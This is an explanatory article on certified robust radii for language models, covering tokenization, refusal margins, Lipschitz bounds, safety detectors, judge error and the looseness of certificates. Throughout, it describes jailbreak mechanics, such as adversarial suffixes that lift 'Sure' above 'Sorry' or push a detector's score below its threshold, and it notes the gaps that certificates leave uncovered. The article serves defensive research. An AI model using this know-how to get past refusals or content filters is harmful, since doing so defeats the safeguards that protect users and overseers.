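# Certified robust radius for language models under token changes: the margin condition and why its bounds are loose

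## Tokens, logits, jailbreaks and proofs of robustness

Language models take text as input in short pieces called tokens. A certified robust radius is a number of tokens for which there is a proof that changing that many or fewer in a given harmful prompt cannot turn a refusal into an answer or get the prompt past a filter that had flagged it. Researchers first developed such proofs for image classifiers and later extended them to chatbots and their filters, where the certified radii are still small. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified a randomised filter built on GPT-4o to an average radius of about two tokens.

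### From text to logits

Before a model can process the request "How do I forge a doctor's signature?", a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives two rules of thumb for English: four characters per token, or three-quarters of a word per token. By either rule, this request is about nine tokens long.

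Token boundaries often fall inside words. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows "tiktoken is great!" split into six tokens: "t", "ik", "token", " is", " great" and "!". Capitals and spaces also affect tokenization, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front may be three different tokens. Chen and colleagues point out that one extra space in a prompt can produce a very different token sequence. A certificate for two token changes therefore does not cover every two-character edit, because a single keystroke may change more than two tokens.

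Every token has an ID number in the model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can handle. The model replaces each ID with an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) learned in training. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), these vectors encode both the meaning and the grammatical role of the tokens. The vocabulary is finite, so the number of embeddings is too. Swapping "forge" for another word therefore moves the input from one vector to another in a single jump.

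The embeddings then pass through the layers of a transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Each layer updates the vectors and mixes information between positions. The prediction of the next token depends on the final vector at the last position, *h*. The model's last component multiplies *h* by a matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry, giving one number per entry, called a logit. *Vocabulary Expansion of Large Language Models via Kullback-Leibler-Based Self-Distillation* (2025) describes the logit as the "score" of a potential next token. For token *i*, with row $w_i$, the logit is the dot product $z_i = w_i \cdot h$.

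Logits can be any size and can be negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only three tokens, and the forgery request gave "Sorry" a logit of 4, "Sure" a logit of 1 and "The" a logit of 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so softmax gives "Sorry" a probability of roughly 94%, "Sure" about 5% and "The" about 2%. When we divide one probability by another, the sum in the denominator cancels, leaving $p_i / p_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$, so the ratio depends only on the gap between the two logits. Here the gap between "Sorry" and "Sure" is 3, which makes "Sorry" about 20 times as likely. We can therefore tell which of two tokens is more likely without knowing the logits of the rest of the vocabulary, and proofs about refusals make heavy use of this.

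To write a whole answer, the system picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the text and runs the computation again on the longer text. Each token thus depends on the prompt and on everything generated so far, and an answer that opens with "Sorry" tends to continue as a refusal. The same computation can also produce a yes-or-no decision. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes how to label a sentence as positive or negative by prompting the model for the sentence's sentiment and comparing the probabilities of the tokens "positive" and "negative". A language model can serve as a content filter in the same way, with the tokens "harmful" and "benign".

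### Refusals, detectors and jailbreaks

Developers train language models further after next-token prediction, because that training alone does not teach a model to refuse a question about forgery. Instruction tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin explain, uses a dataset of instructions, each paired with an appropriate response. Safety training can work the same way, pairing harmful requests with refusals. In the example, this raises the logit of "Sorry" relative to that of "Sure". The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes the purpose of such methods as making harmful capabilities harder to access, which is a weaker aim than removing them.

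Many systems add a detector, a model that labels a prompt harmful or benign before the main model answers it. Some detectors also check the answer. Chen and colleagues treat a detector as a function from a token sequence to a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 for harmful text and close to 0 otherwise. The system blocks the prompt when the number exceeds a threshold, which the operator can lower to make the filter more cautious. This second line of defence may not be independent of the first. NIST warns that attackers can also target detectors, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

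A jailbreak is a prompt written or altered to get around restrictions on a model's output, for instance to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. In one common form, the attacker leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends a string of tokens called an adversarial suffix. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, show a case in which a model refuses a dangerous request and then answers it once about half a dozen unrelated words are added to the end. A human reader would see the same request both times. In the three-token example, a suffix succeeds if it raises "Sure" above "Sorry". Against a detector, it succeeds if it lowers the score below the threshold.

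### Attacks bound robustness from above, proofs from below

Testers usually check whether a model withstands jailbreaks by trying some. If an attack on the forgery prompt finds a set of five token changes that produces an answer, the prompt's true radius, meaning the largest number of changes that can never flip the decision, is at most four. A failed attack shows only that this attack found nothing with this much computing time, and another attack might succeed with two changes.

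The same holds for a whole set of prompts. If an attack breaks 30 prompts out of 50, at most 40% of them are robust, and the actual share may be as low as zero. Testing thus gives an upper bound on robustness, which a stronger attack can lower. The strongest tests are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the model and its defence. According to Chen and colleagues, the robustness measured by such a test is at least as high as the worst-case robustness, since the search may miss a successful attack. It should also be no higher than the robustness that a less informed attacker would measure, because extra information should not make an attacker weaker.

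Published defences show how far an upper bound can exceed the true value. NIST describes a history of defences that their designers tested against weak attacks and that stronger attacks then broke. Carlini and Wagner defeated ten methods for detecting adversarial inputs, and Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen defences by designing an attack for each. Randomness in a defence makes the problem worse. When Chen and colleagues attacked randomised defences with 20-token suffixes, measured robustness stayed above 60%, but they do not believe the figure because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request means. They think the random changes hinder the attacker's search without removing the inputs it is looking for. NIST adds that evaluations measure vulnerability at one moment and may underestimate what people with more time, resources or luck can find.

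Trying every possible change is infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a nine-token prompt has about 900,000 variants that differ in one token, about 360 billion that differ in two, and more than 80 quadrillion that differ in three.

A certificate replaces the search with a proof that the decision is the same for every input in a set specified beforehand, such as all sequences that differ from the original in at most two tokens. If the proof is correct, the true radius is at least two, whatever attack anyone invents later. Together with the attack that succeeded with five changes, this lower bound would place the true radius of the forgery prompt from two to four. The guarantee covers only the stated set, so a certificate for two substituted tokens gives no protection against a suffix of twenty tokens.

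### Sound but incomplete

The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) defines two terms from logic. A proof method is sound if every statement it can prove is true, and complete if it can prove every true statement. A sound certification method is never wrong when it certifies a prompt as robust, though certificates based on random sampling guarantee this only with a chosen level of confidence. An incomplete method may fail to certify a prompt that is robust.

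Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe a verifier as a program that either establishes robustness at a given input or returns "unknown". With an incomplete verifier, "unknown" can mean either that a successful attack exists or that none exists and the method was too crude to prove it. A complete verifier would settle which by producing the input that flips the decision, if there is one. A certified radius of zero therefore does not show that a prompt is fragile, since the true radius might be four.

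Incompleteness usually comes from approximation. The set of outputs a network can produce from the allowed inputs has a complicated shape, so the verifier computes a larger, simpler set that is certain to contain it. The method is sound because if no output in the larger set flips the decision, none in the real set does. But an output in the larger set that flips the decision may be one the network could never produce, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

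People accept this because complete verification takes too much computation. Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete for ordinary feed-forward networks with the common ReLU activation, as Brau and colleagues recount. No known method solves every case of an NP-complete problem in a manageable time as the problem grows. *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports that no fast method can always certify even a fixed fraction of the true radius, such as half, unless the widely held conjecture that P and NP differ is false. These results concern the worst case, so a fast method may still do well on a particular network.

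A prompt can therefore be robust without a certificate. Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and the ability to prove it are logically independent. Heavy training may make a model very hard to fool even though nobody can prove that it is. For a simple linear classifier, we can calculate the exact distance from an input to the point where the decision flips, but that distance may be tiny.

They also point out that a certificate shows that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. If a detector labels the forgery request benign, a certificate for that decision proves that the detector will make the same mistake on every nearby prompt. A certificate against jailbreaks is therefore useful only where the model already refuses the original prompt or the detector already flags it.

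### From pixels to words

Researchers had shown how to evade simple spam classifiers by 2004, but certificates grew out of work on images. Around 2013 two groups, one led by Biggio and the other by Szegedy, found independently that small calculated changes to an input could make a neural network misclassify it. In an image the change could be too faint for a person to see. A decade of defences and stronger attacks followed, which Delattre and Cao call a game of cat and mouse, and certificates were an attempt to end it with guarantees that no later attack could overturn. Images suit certificates because pixel values vary almost continuously, which gives "small" a natural measure, and because a change that nobody can see leaves the right label the same. Text has neither property. Tokens are discrete, and Delattre and Cao list the lack of a clear notion of a small change among the obstacles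 to certifying prompts. NIST adds that an adversarial text has to respect meaning. The number of changed tokens does not measure how much the meaning changes, since a paraphrase can replace every word of a request without changing what is requested, and one new word can reverse it.

Replacing "forge" with "verify" in the forgery request gives "How do I verify a doctor's signature?", which a pharmacist might reasonably ask. If each verb is a single token, the prompts differ by one token, so a detector that labels both correctly has a true radius of zero on the harmful prompt. A certificate of radius one for that prompt would prove that the detector flags every prompt one token away, wrongly including the pharmacist's question.

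## What the radius measures when outputs are harmful or benign

A certificate is a proof about a decision, but a language model produces text, so the prompts or answers must first be sorted into harmful and benign. If every distinct answer counted as a separate decision, "Sorry, I can't help" and "I'm sorry, I can't help" would be different outcomes. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that the number of outcomes would then be the vocabulary size raised to the power of the longest answer's length, which makes this kind of certification useless.

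### Three ways to get a decision from text

Chen and colleagues describe three ways to reduce text to a decision. Each defines a score between 0 and 1 that is high when the system resists the harmful request, and a threshold τ that the score must reach. They average the score over randomly altered copies of the prompt, but the reductions apply to any score.

The simplest reduction certifies only the detector, using its output as the score. If no change of up to *d* tokens brings the score below τ, the filter blocks every such variant, regardless of how the main model would have answered. Chen and colleagues instructed their detectors to label unclear requests as safe to reduce false alarms, and a harmful request that gets through for that reason has no certificate. The proof also puts no limit on false alarms.

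Another reduction uses the fact that many jailbreaks try to make the model open with "sure". Here the score is the probability that the model does not output "sure", and the threshold is $1 - 1/|\mathcal{V}|$, where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the size of the vocabulary. The probabilities of all $|\mathcal{V}|$ tokens add up to one, so the largest is at least $1/|\mathcal{V}|$, and a token below that level cannot be the most likely one. With 50,257 tokens, the probability of "sure" has to stay below about 0.002%. This test is so strict that a model that gives "Sorry" 94% and "Sure" 5% fails it, even though "Sorry" is far more likely.

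Passing the test proves that a system that always picks the most likely token will not open with "sure". A system that samples its tokens could still open with it, though less than once in 50,257 attempts on average. The proof does not cover harmful answers that open with "Here" or "First", and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it does not apply to attacks with a different target. It also assumes that the first token determines what kind of answer follows.

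The most general reduction lets the model answer and has a judge, usually another language model, label the answer safe or unsafe. The score is the probability of a safe verdict. This works whatever words the answer begins with, and the same construction could certify correct code or mathematics. But a score of at least τ proves only that the answer is safe with probability τ or more, so with τ at 0.9, one answer in ten could be harmful. A useful guarantee therefore needs τ close to 1, whereas a detector's threshold can be very low because flagging a prompt on weak evidence leads at worst to an unnecessary refusal. Chen and colleagues expect certificates for full answers to be difficult in practice, and their experiments certify only detectors.

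### When the judge is wrong

A certificate based on a judge concerns the judge's verdicts, which may differ from the facts. Seferis and colleagues tried to correct for this. They worked with models that take an image and a text prompt, and they certified against changes to the image only, but their correction applies to any answer that a judge sorts into two classes. Let *p* be the true share of harmless answers, *q* the share that the judge labels harmless, and ε the judge's error rate. The judge labels an answer harmless either correctly, when it is harmless, or by mistake, when it is harmful:

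$$q = p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\varepsilon \quad\text{and therefore}\quad p = \frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the judge labels 90% of answers harmless and errs 5% of the time, the true share is 0.85/0.9, or about 94%. The true share is higher than the measured share *q* whenever *q* is above a half and the error rate ε is below a half. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the bound remains valid even if one ignores the judge's errors.

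The derivation assumes that the judge mislabels harmful and harmless answers at the same rate, and the conclusion fails without that assumption. If the judge tends to miss harmful answers, the certificate overstates robustness. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are harmless, and the judge passes all 60 plus 10 of the 40 harmful ones. It has labelled 70% of the answers harmless with an overall error rate of 10%, and the formula then estimates that 75% are harmless, when the true figure is 60%.

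Real judges do seem to be biased. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) compared seven safety judges on the same outputs using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Two of the judges built on language models had a kappa of 0.668, but another pair had only 0.033. Judges that look for compliance differed systematically from judges that look for listed categories of harm. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that language models judge explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. The same model and prompt could therefore have different radii under different judges.

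Judges may also make more errors on the outputs that attacks produce. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,442 human-verified samples from adversarial tests and found them on average only slightly better than a coin flip. At an error rate of exactly one half, the denominator in the formula is zero and the verdicts carry no information. The study also found that standard judges overestimate how often attacks succeed. A certificate based on such overestimates would be too cautious, which is safer than being too lenient, but a judge may not err in the same direction on every kind of prompt.

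### The radius of a harmful prompt

Take a harmful prompt *x* that the system already blocks or refuses, and let *g* be the score from any of the three reductions, so that $g(x) \ge \tau$. Let $D(x, x')$ be the distance from *x* to an altered prompt *x'*. The true radius of *x* is

$$R(x) = \max\{\, d : g(x') \ge \tau \ \text{ for every } x' \text{ with } D(x,x') \le d \,\}$$

A certified radius is any number that a proof shows to be no larger than $R(x)$. To obtain one, the verifier looks for a lower bound on the scores of all allowed *x'*. If that bound is at least τ for all prompts within distance two, the certified radius is at least two.

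The radius depends on the threshold τ as well as on the prompt. Suppose a detector gives the forgery request from earlier a score of 0.9, and the lowest scores within one and two token changes are 0.6 and 0.3. The true radius is then one if τ is 0.5 and at least two if τ is 0.2.

Most work on text classifiers uses a two-sided definition of robustness. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), for example, requires that the predicted label stay the same on every nearby text, whatever that label is. This suits film reviews, where mistaking praise for criticism is as bad as the reverse. An attacker who wants forgery instructions, however, gains only when a harmful prompt passes as benign. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) formalised this one-sided problem, using the example of spammers, who want spam labelled as ordinary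 mail and have no interest in the opposite error. *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks* (2023) gives the example of an attacker who wants a car's image classifier to miss a pedestrian. For prompts, *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) states its guarantee against appended text for harmful prompts only.

The one-sided version is easier to verify because benign prompts need no radius and harmful ones need only a lower bound on a single score. However, it favors detectors that over-block. A detector that flags every prompt has an infinite radius on every harmful one, so a radius means little without the false-alarm rate. The definition also covers every altered prompt, whether or not it is still harmful.

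### What counts as one change

The formula leaves open how to measure *D*, and researchers have made several choices. The most common is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two sequences of equal length differ:

$$\|x - x'\|_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[x_i \ne x'_i]$$

The sum counts the substituted tokens and is undefined for prompts of different lengths. The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of substitutions, insertions and deletions that turns one sequence into the other. These edits can be to tokens, or to characters as in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025). Work on suffix attacks often counts only the tokens added at the end.

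The table below applies these measures to three edits of "How do I forge a doctor's signature?", assuming that the prompt is nine tokens long and each new word is one token. For the Hamming distance, a blank filler token at the end brings the shorter prompt to ten tokens.

| Edit | Hamming distance | Levenshtein, tokens | Levenshtein, characters | Appended tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "forge" with "copy" | 1 | 1 | 4 | not covered |
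| Insert "quickly" before "forge" | 7 | 1 | 8 | not covered |
| Add "Thanks" at the end | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The insertion counts as seven changes under the Hamming distance because it shifts every later token one place to the right. A Hamming certificate of radius six would not cover it, although a reader would see only one added word.

One can also measure how far the embeddings move, usually as the straight-line distance between the old and new vectors. Suppose the embeddings had only two dimensions, with "forge" at (3, 1), "copy" at (3, 2) and "bake" at (0, 5). Replacing "forge" with "copy" would move the embedding by 1, and replacing it with "bake" would move it by 5, although each is a single substitution. An embedding certificate of radius 2 would cover "copy" but not "bake". To cover every one-token change, the radius would have to exceed the largest distance from a replaced token to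 any entry in the vocabulary. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) note in *AdaptDel* that the embedding-space certificates they discuss typically fail to cover edits of any size.

A token-level Levenshtein certificate of radius two covers any two substitutions or two appended tokens, because each substitution or appended token counts as one Levenshtein edit. A Hamming certificate of radius two does not cover insertions or deletions, a limitation that Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their results. Covering more kinds of edits does not necessarily reduce the radius. The bound in *CERT-ED* (2024) is lowest when every edit is a substitution, so excluding insertions and deletions would not raise the radius it certifies.

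Researchers can also restrict the edits to those an attacker can make. *RS-Del* (2023) gives the example of an attacker who can substitute and insert but not delete. Huang and colleagues point out that the distance may then differ depending on the direction. If only insertions count, the prompt with "quickly" is one step from the original, but the original can't be reached from that prompt.

Two certificates with the same radius may guarantee different things, and the unit is not always obvious from the number. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) expresses the radius as a percentage of words, so 5% is one word in a 20-word text and ten in a 200-word text. Wang and colleagues use a language model to remove the less informative words, then certify the shortened text. One change to the original prompt could alter which words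 are kept, so a radius of two on the shortened text does not carry over to the original prompt.

### Finding the exact radius by enumeration

For very small radii, a computer can test every allowed change instead of relying on a bound. For example, with the 50,257-entry vocabulary that Chen and colleagues used for certification, each token in a harmful prompt has 50,256 possible replacements. If the prompt has 20 tokens and only substitutions are allowed, there are 20 × 50,256 = 1,005,120 prompts at distance one. If the detector misses any of them, the true radius is zero. If it flags them all, this proves that the radius is at least one. A detector that handles a thousand prompts per second would finish in about 17 minutes.

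To show that the radius is at least two, the computer also has to test every pair of substitutions. There are 190 ways to choose two positions out of 20, and 50,256² combinations of replacements for each:

$$190 \times 50{,}256^2 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{11}$$

At the same speed, the search over pairs takes about 15 years for one prompt. Three substitutions give about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ prompts, which would take more than four million years to search. A thousand machines would cut the search over pairs to about six days, but the search over triples would still take thousands of years.

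The number of prompts within a given distance depends on which edits the distance allows. Allowing insertions and deletions as well roughly doubles the number of prompts at distance one, since there are about a million possible insertions and at most 20 deletions. If only appending is allowed, there are 50,257 one-token suffixes and about 2.5 billion two-token suffixes, so searching all the two-token suffixes would take a month instead of 15 years.

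Enumeration is even slower when the score is an average over random copies of the prompt. Chen and colleagues ran the detector on a million copies to estimate the score of each harmful prompt. Doing the same for every one-token substitution would take about a trillion runs. A bound avoids these runs by using known facts about the original prompt or the network to limit the scores of all the variants at once.

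### From one prompt to many

A certified radius applies to only one prompt. If a detector has a certified radius of three on the forgery request, that guarantee does not cover a request about picking locks, or even a paraphrase of the forgery request outside the certified distance. To describe a detector as a whole, researchers certify a set of test prompts and summarise the results.

One summary is certified accuracy at distance *d*, the share of test inputs whose certified radius is at least *d*. Zhang and colleagues write it, for *n* inputs with certified radii $r_1, \dots, r_n$, as

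$$\text{certified accuracy at } d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[r_i \ge d]$$

In safety evaluations, the inputs are harmful prompts, and a prompt that the detector misses should count as a failure at every distance, including zero. The other common summary is the average certified radius. When the radii are whole numbers, this average is the sum of the certified accuracies at distances one, two, three and so on, so very different detectors can have the same average. For example, if one detector has a radius of 2 on each of five prompts and another has radii of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, both average 2, but certified accuracy at distance one is 100% for the first and 20% for the second.

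Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, showed that this happens in practice with image classifiers. Training methods that raised the average radius made the models less robust on hard images. They matched earlier progress, and reached the best average radius on a standard image benchmark, by discarding hard images and concentrating on easy ones. They also proved that a trivial classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius, and the equivalent for prompts is a detector that flags everything.

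Huang and colleagues also count the different inputs inside the certified region, and report improvements of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the median count. In the 20-token example, going from one substitution to two multiplies the number of prompts by almost half a million. With a vocabulary of that size, 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only about five or six additional edits.

When certificates are based on sampling, certifying more prompts raises the chance that at least one certificate is wrong. Chen and colleagues certified 50 prompts, each with 99% confidence, and did not correct for the number of prompts. If each certificate had the full 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of the 50 was wrong would be about 40%.

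## The margin condition, step by step

The simplest way to replace enumeration with a bound is to compare the refusal margin with a limit on how far the allowed token changes can move it. The margin measures how strongly the model prefers refusing the original prompt to answering it. If the margin is larger than the limit, no allowed change can flip the decision.

### The refusal margin

Suppose we list some tokens that typically open a refusal, $\mathcal{R}$, and some that typically open an answer, $\mathcal{C}$. The refusal margin is the logit of the strongest refusal token minus the logit of the strongest compliance token:

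$$s(x) = \max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} z_r(x) - \max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} z_c(x)$$

Li, Wu and Liu (2026) call this quantity the logit gap in *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary*. Their refusal list contains "I", "Sorry", "As", "No", "Unfortunately" and "cannot", and their compliance list contains "Sure", "Okay", "Here" and "Step". In the forgery example, the margin is 3.

When the margin is positive, at least one refusal token has a higher logit than every listed compliance token, so a system that always picks the most likely token cannot start its response with a listed compliance token. A positive margin is easier to achieve than passing the earlier test on the probability of "sure", which the forgery example failed. The decision flips when an altered prompt lowers the margin to zero or below.

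### From the margin to a safe distance

We can treat a prompt as one long vector *x* by joining the embeddings of its tokens end to end. A Lipschitz constant for the margin is a number *L* such that, for any two inputs,

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the straight-line distance between them. If *L* is 2, moving the input by a distance of 3 changes the margin by at most 6.

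The proof of the margin condition is short. Suppose some input *x'* flips the decision, so that $s(x') \le 0$. Then

$$s(x) \le s(x) - s(x') \le L\,\|x - x'\| \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \|x - x'\| \ge \frac{s(x)}{L}$$

Every input that flips the decision is at least $s(x)/L$ away from the original. With a margin $s(x)$ of 8 and an $L$ of 2, the safe distance is 4. Brau and colleagues point out that once $L$ is known, a certificate takes only a single run of the model, because that run produces the margin.

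Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, proved a version of this result for any classifier whose scores vary smoothly with the input. Their proof follows the straight line from *x* to *x'*. The change in the margin along that line is at most the steepest slope on it times its length, so a flip needs either a steep slope or a long line. Slopes elsewhere in the input space do not matter. If $L_R$ is a Lipschitz constant that holds within distance *R* of *x*, the safe distance is

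$$\min\left\{\frac{s(x)}{L_R},\; R\right\}$$

The safe distance is capped at *R* because $L_R$ bounds slopes only within distance *R* of the prompt. We can choose the *R* that gives the largest safe distance. Suppose the margin is 8, and $L_R$ is 2 for *R* = 3 and 4 for *R* = 10. The smaller ball gives a safe distance of 3, since 8/2 = 4 exceeds the cap, and the larger ball gives a safe distance of 8/4 = 2.

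Hein and Andriushchenko argue for local constants on the grounds that an ideal robust classifier would be nearly flat over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. A global constant has to cover the sharpest transition in the whole input space, even when the input is far from it. In their experiments on networks with one hidden layer, the local bounds were up to eight times smaller than the global ones.

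### Where the factors 2 and √2 come from

Some versions of the condition divide the margin by 2*L* or √2·*L*. The argument is the same, but *L* bounds something other than the margin.

Suppose *L* is a Lipschitz constant for each logit separately. When the input moves by a distance *d*, the refusal logit can fall by up to *Ld* and the compliance logit can rise by up to *Ld*. The margin can therefore shrink by up to 2*Ld*, so the safe distance is $s(x)/2L$. This still holds if a different compliance token takes the lead, such as when "Here" overtakes "Sure". *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) proves the lemma needed for this case, that the maximum of several numbers cannot change by more than the largest change in any one of them.

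If *L* instead bounds the change in the whole vector of logits, measured as a straight-line distance, it limits the changes in the two logits jointly. Let *a* be the fall in the strongest refusal logit and *b* the rise in the strongest compliance logit. Then $a^2 + b^2 \le (Ld)^2$. The margin shrinks by $a + b$, which is largest when *a* and *b* both equal $Ld/\sqrt{2}$, for a worst-case loss of $\sqrt{2}\,Ld$. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore require the margin to be at least $\sqrt{2}\,Ld$.

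Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, reach the same constant by a shorter argument that skips a step. They treat the winning logit and the next-highest logit as a pair and apply the rule that squared Lipschitz constants add, which gives √2·*L* for the pair. But subtracting one logit from the other can multiply the change by a further √2, so the rule alone gives only 2*L* for the difference. Their constant is still correct because *L* already bounds the joint change in the two logits.

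The factor also depends on the distance measure. Brau and colleagues' general formula gives √2 for straight-line distance and 2 for the largest change in any single coordinate. In the second case, *L* limits each logit separately, so both logits can move by the full amount.

Bounding the margin directly can give a much larger safe distance than bounding the logits separately or jointly. Suppose that moving the input one unit in one direction raises the logit of "Sorry" by 100 and the logit of "Sure" by 99, and that moving it in other directions has no effect. Bounding each logit separately allows the margin to fall by 200 per unit, and bounding them jointly allows about 199, but the margin actually changes by only 1. If the margin is 8, the safe distance is about 0.04 with either of these bounds and 8 with the direct bound. Hein and Andriushchenko note that small constants for the individual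 scores imply a small constant for their difference, but that the difference can have a small constant even when the individual scores do not.

A middle option uses the last layer of the language model. Each logit is a dot product $w_i \cdot h$, so the difference between two logits is $(w_i - w_j) \cdot h$. If $h$ moves by at most $L_h$ per unit of input, the difference moves by at most $L_h \|w_i - w_j\|$ per unit of input, which is small when $w_i$ and $w_j$ are similar. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this form in their experiments. For lists of tokens, we can take the strongest refusal token on the original prompt and check that its lead over each compliance token exceeds the bound for that pair.

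### Counting tokens instead of distance

An attacker replaces tokens, so the safe distance has to become a number of substitutions. Let *D* be the largest straight-line distance between any two token embeddings in the vocabulary. Replacing one token moves one block of the long vector by at most *D* and leaves the other blocks alone. Squared distances add across blocks, so *k* substitutions move the input by at most $\sqrt{k D^2} = \sqrt{k}\,D$. The margin condition for *k* tokens is therefore

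$$s(x) > L\sqrt{k}\,D \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad k < \left(\frac{s(x)}{L D}\right)^2$$

With a margin of 8, a *D* of 1.5 and an *L* of 2, seven substitutions can lower the margin by at most 3√7, or about 7.94, which leaves it just above zero. Eight could lower it by up to 8.49, so the certified radius is 7. If *L* is 20 instead, the bound allows a single substitution to lower the margin by 30, so the radius is zero. Certifying even one token requires an *L* below 8/1.5, or about 5.3.

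The same value of *L* certifies different numbers of tokens depending on what *L* bounds. The table uses the margin and *D* from the example.

| Value of *L* | *L* bounds the margin | *L* bounds the logit vector (factor √2) | *L* bounds each logit (factor 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the product of *L* and *D* matters. Doubling every embedding and halving it again in the next step would double *D* and halve *L* without changing the model's behaviour. A low Lipschitz constant therefore means little unless the spacing of the embeddings is also known.

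Using the same *D* for every position also makes the bound looser than necessary, since some tokens lie closer to the rest of the vocabulary than others. A tighter bound takes the distance from each token in the prompt to its farthest possible replacement and adds up the squares of the *k* largest distances. The square root of that sum limits how far *k* substitutions can move the input. Suppose *L* is 4 and the margin is 8. With *D* at 1.5 for every position, the condition certifies one substitution. If only one token has a replacement as far away as 1.5 and the others have none beyond 1, two substitutions move the input by at most √(2.25 + 1), or about 1.8. The margin then falls by at most about 7.2, so the condition certifies two substitutions.

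Useful models make the condition harder to satisfy. Suppose a model refuses the forgery request with a margin of 8 and answers the pharmacist's question, which has "verify" in place of "forge", with a margin of −5. The margin drops by 13 across a distance of at most 1.5, so any valid global *L* is at least about 8.7. With that *L*, the condition correctly certifies no tokens for the forgery request, because its true radius is zero. But a global constant applies to every prompt. A request about picking locks might also have a margin of 8 and no harmless prompt within three token changes, and the condition would still certify nothing for it. $L \cdot D$ is at least as large as the biggest jump in the margin between any two prompts that differ in one token. A model that distinguishes harmful from harmless requests by a single word has large jumps, and the condition can certify only prompts whose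 margins are larger still. A local constant helps if the jumps are far from the prompt.

### Bounding one substitution at a time

The embeddings are not essential to the argument. Let Δ be a number such that replacing any one token, in any prompt, changes the margin by at most Δ. To get from the original prompt to a variant with *k* substitutions, we can make the substitutions one after another. Each step lowers the margin by at most Δ, so the total loss is at most *k*Δ, and the decision cannot flip if

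$$s(x) > k\,\Delta$$

The product $L \cdot D$ is always a valid Δ, but using it this way gives a looser bound than the embedding version, because the permitted loss grows in proportion to *k* rather than to its square root. With *L* at 2 and *D* at 1.5, Δ is 3, and a margin of 8 certifies changes to only two tokens, compared with seven in the embedding version.

The advantage of the discrete version is that Δ has to cover only real tokens, whereas *L* also covers every point between and around them. In the example, the embedding version certifies nothing if *L* is 20, but the discrete version certifies three tokens for the same model if no real substitution moves the margin by more than 2.

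Δ has to hold in any prompt because later substitutions are made in text that earlier ones have changed. Suppose two substitutions each lower a margin of 8 to 7 on their own, but together lower it to −1. Tests on the original prompt would suggest a Δ of 1 and a radius of seven, although the true radius is at most one. The valid Δ is at least 8, because the second substitution lowers the margin from 7 to −1 once the first is in place. A certificate of *k* tokens only needs Δ to hold for prompts within *k* − 1 substitutions of the original, but even that set is too large to search unless *k* is very small.

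The typical effect of a change can be misleading on real models. Li and colleagues tried about 520,000 single-character changes to harmful prompts on four open models. Depending on the model, only 13% to 25% of the changes moved the margin by more than 1. On one prompt, however, eight small edits together lowered the margin from 23 to −5, a drop of 28, so at least one of them must have lowered it by 3.5 or more. Any valid Δ for edits of that kind is therefore at least 3.5, and the discrete condition could certify at most six of them on that prompt, however Δ is computed. These were character edits, not single-token substitutions.

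### A failed condition, and a large margin

The margin condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, because the bound assumes that every change moves the margin in the harmful direction as steeply as *L* allows. The steepest slope may occur in a part of the input space that no variant reaches, or in a direction that strengthens refusal. The bound also covers points that don't correspond to any text. For example, a ball large enough to contain every single-token substitution also contains inputs in which all nine embeddings of the forgery prompt have shifted slightly, and an attacker who types words can't produce those inputs.

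Hein and Andriushchenko show that their bound is exact for a linear classifier with continuous inputs, because an attacker can move the input straight towards the boundary and reach it at the certified distance. With tokens, the bound is usually loose even for a linear margin, since there may be no token in that direction.

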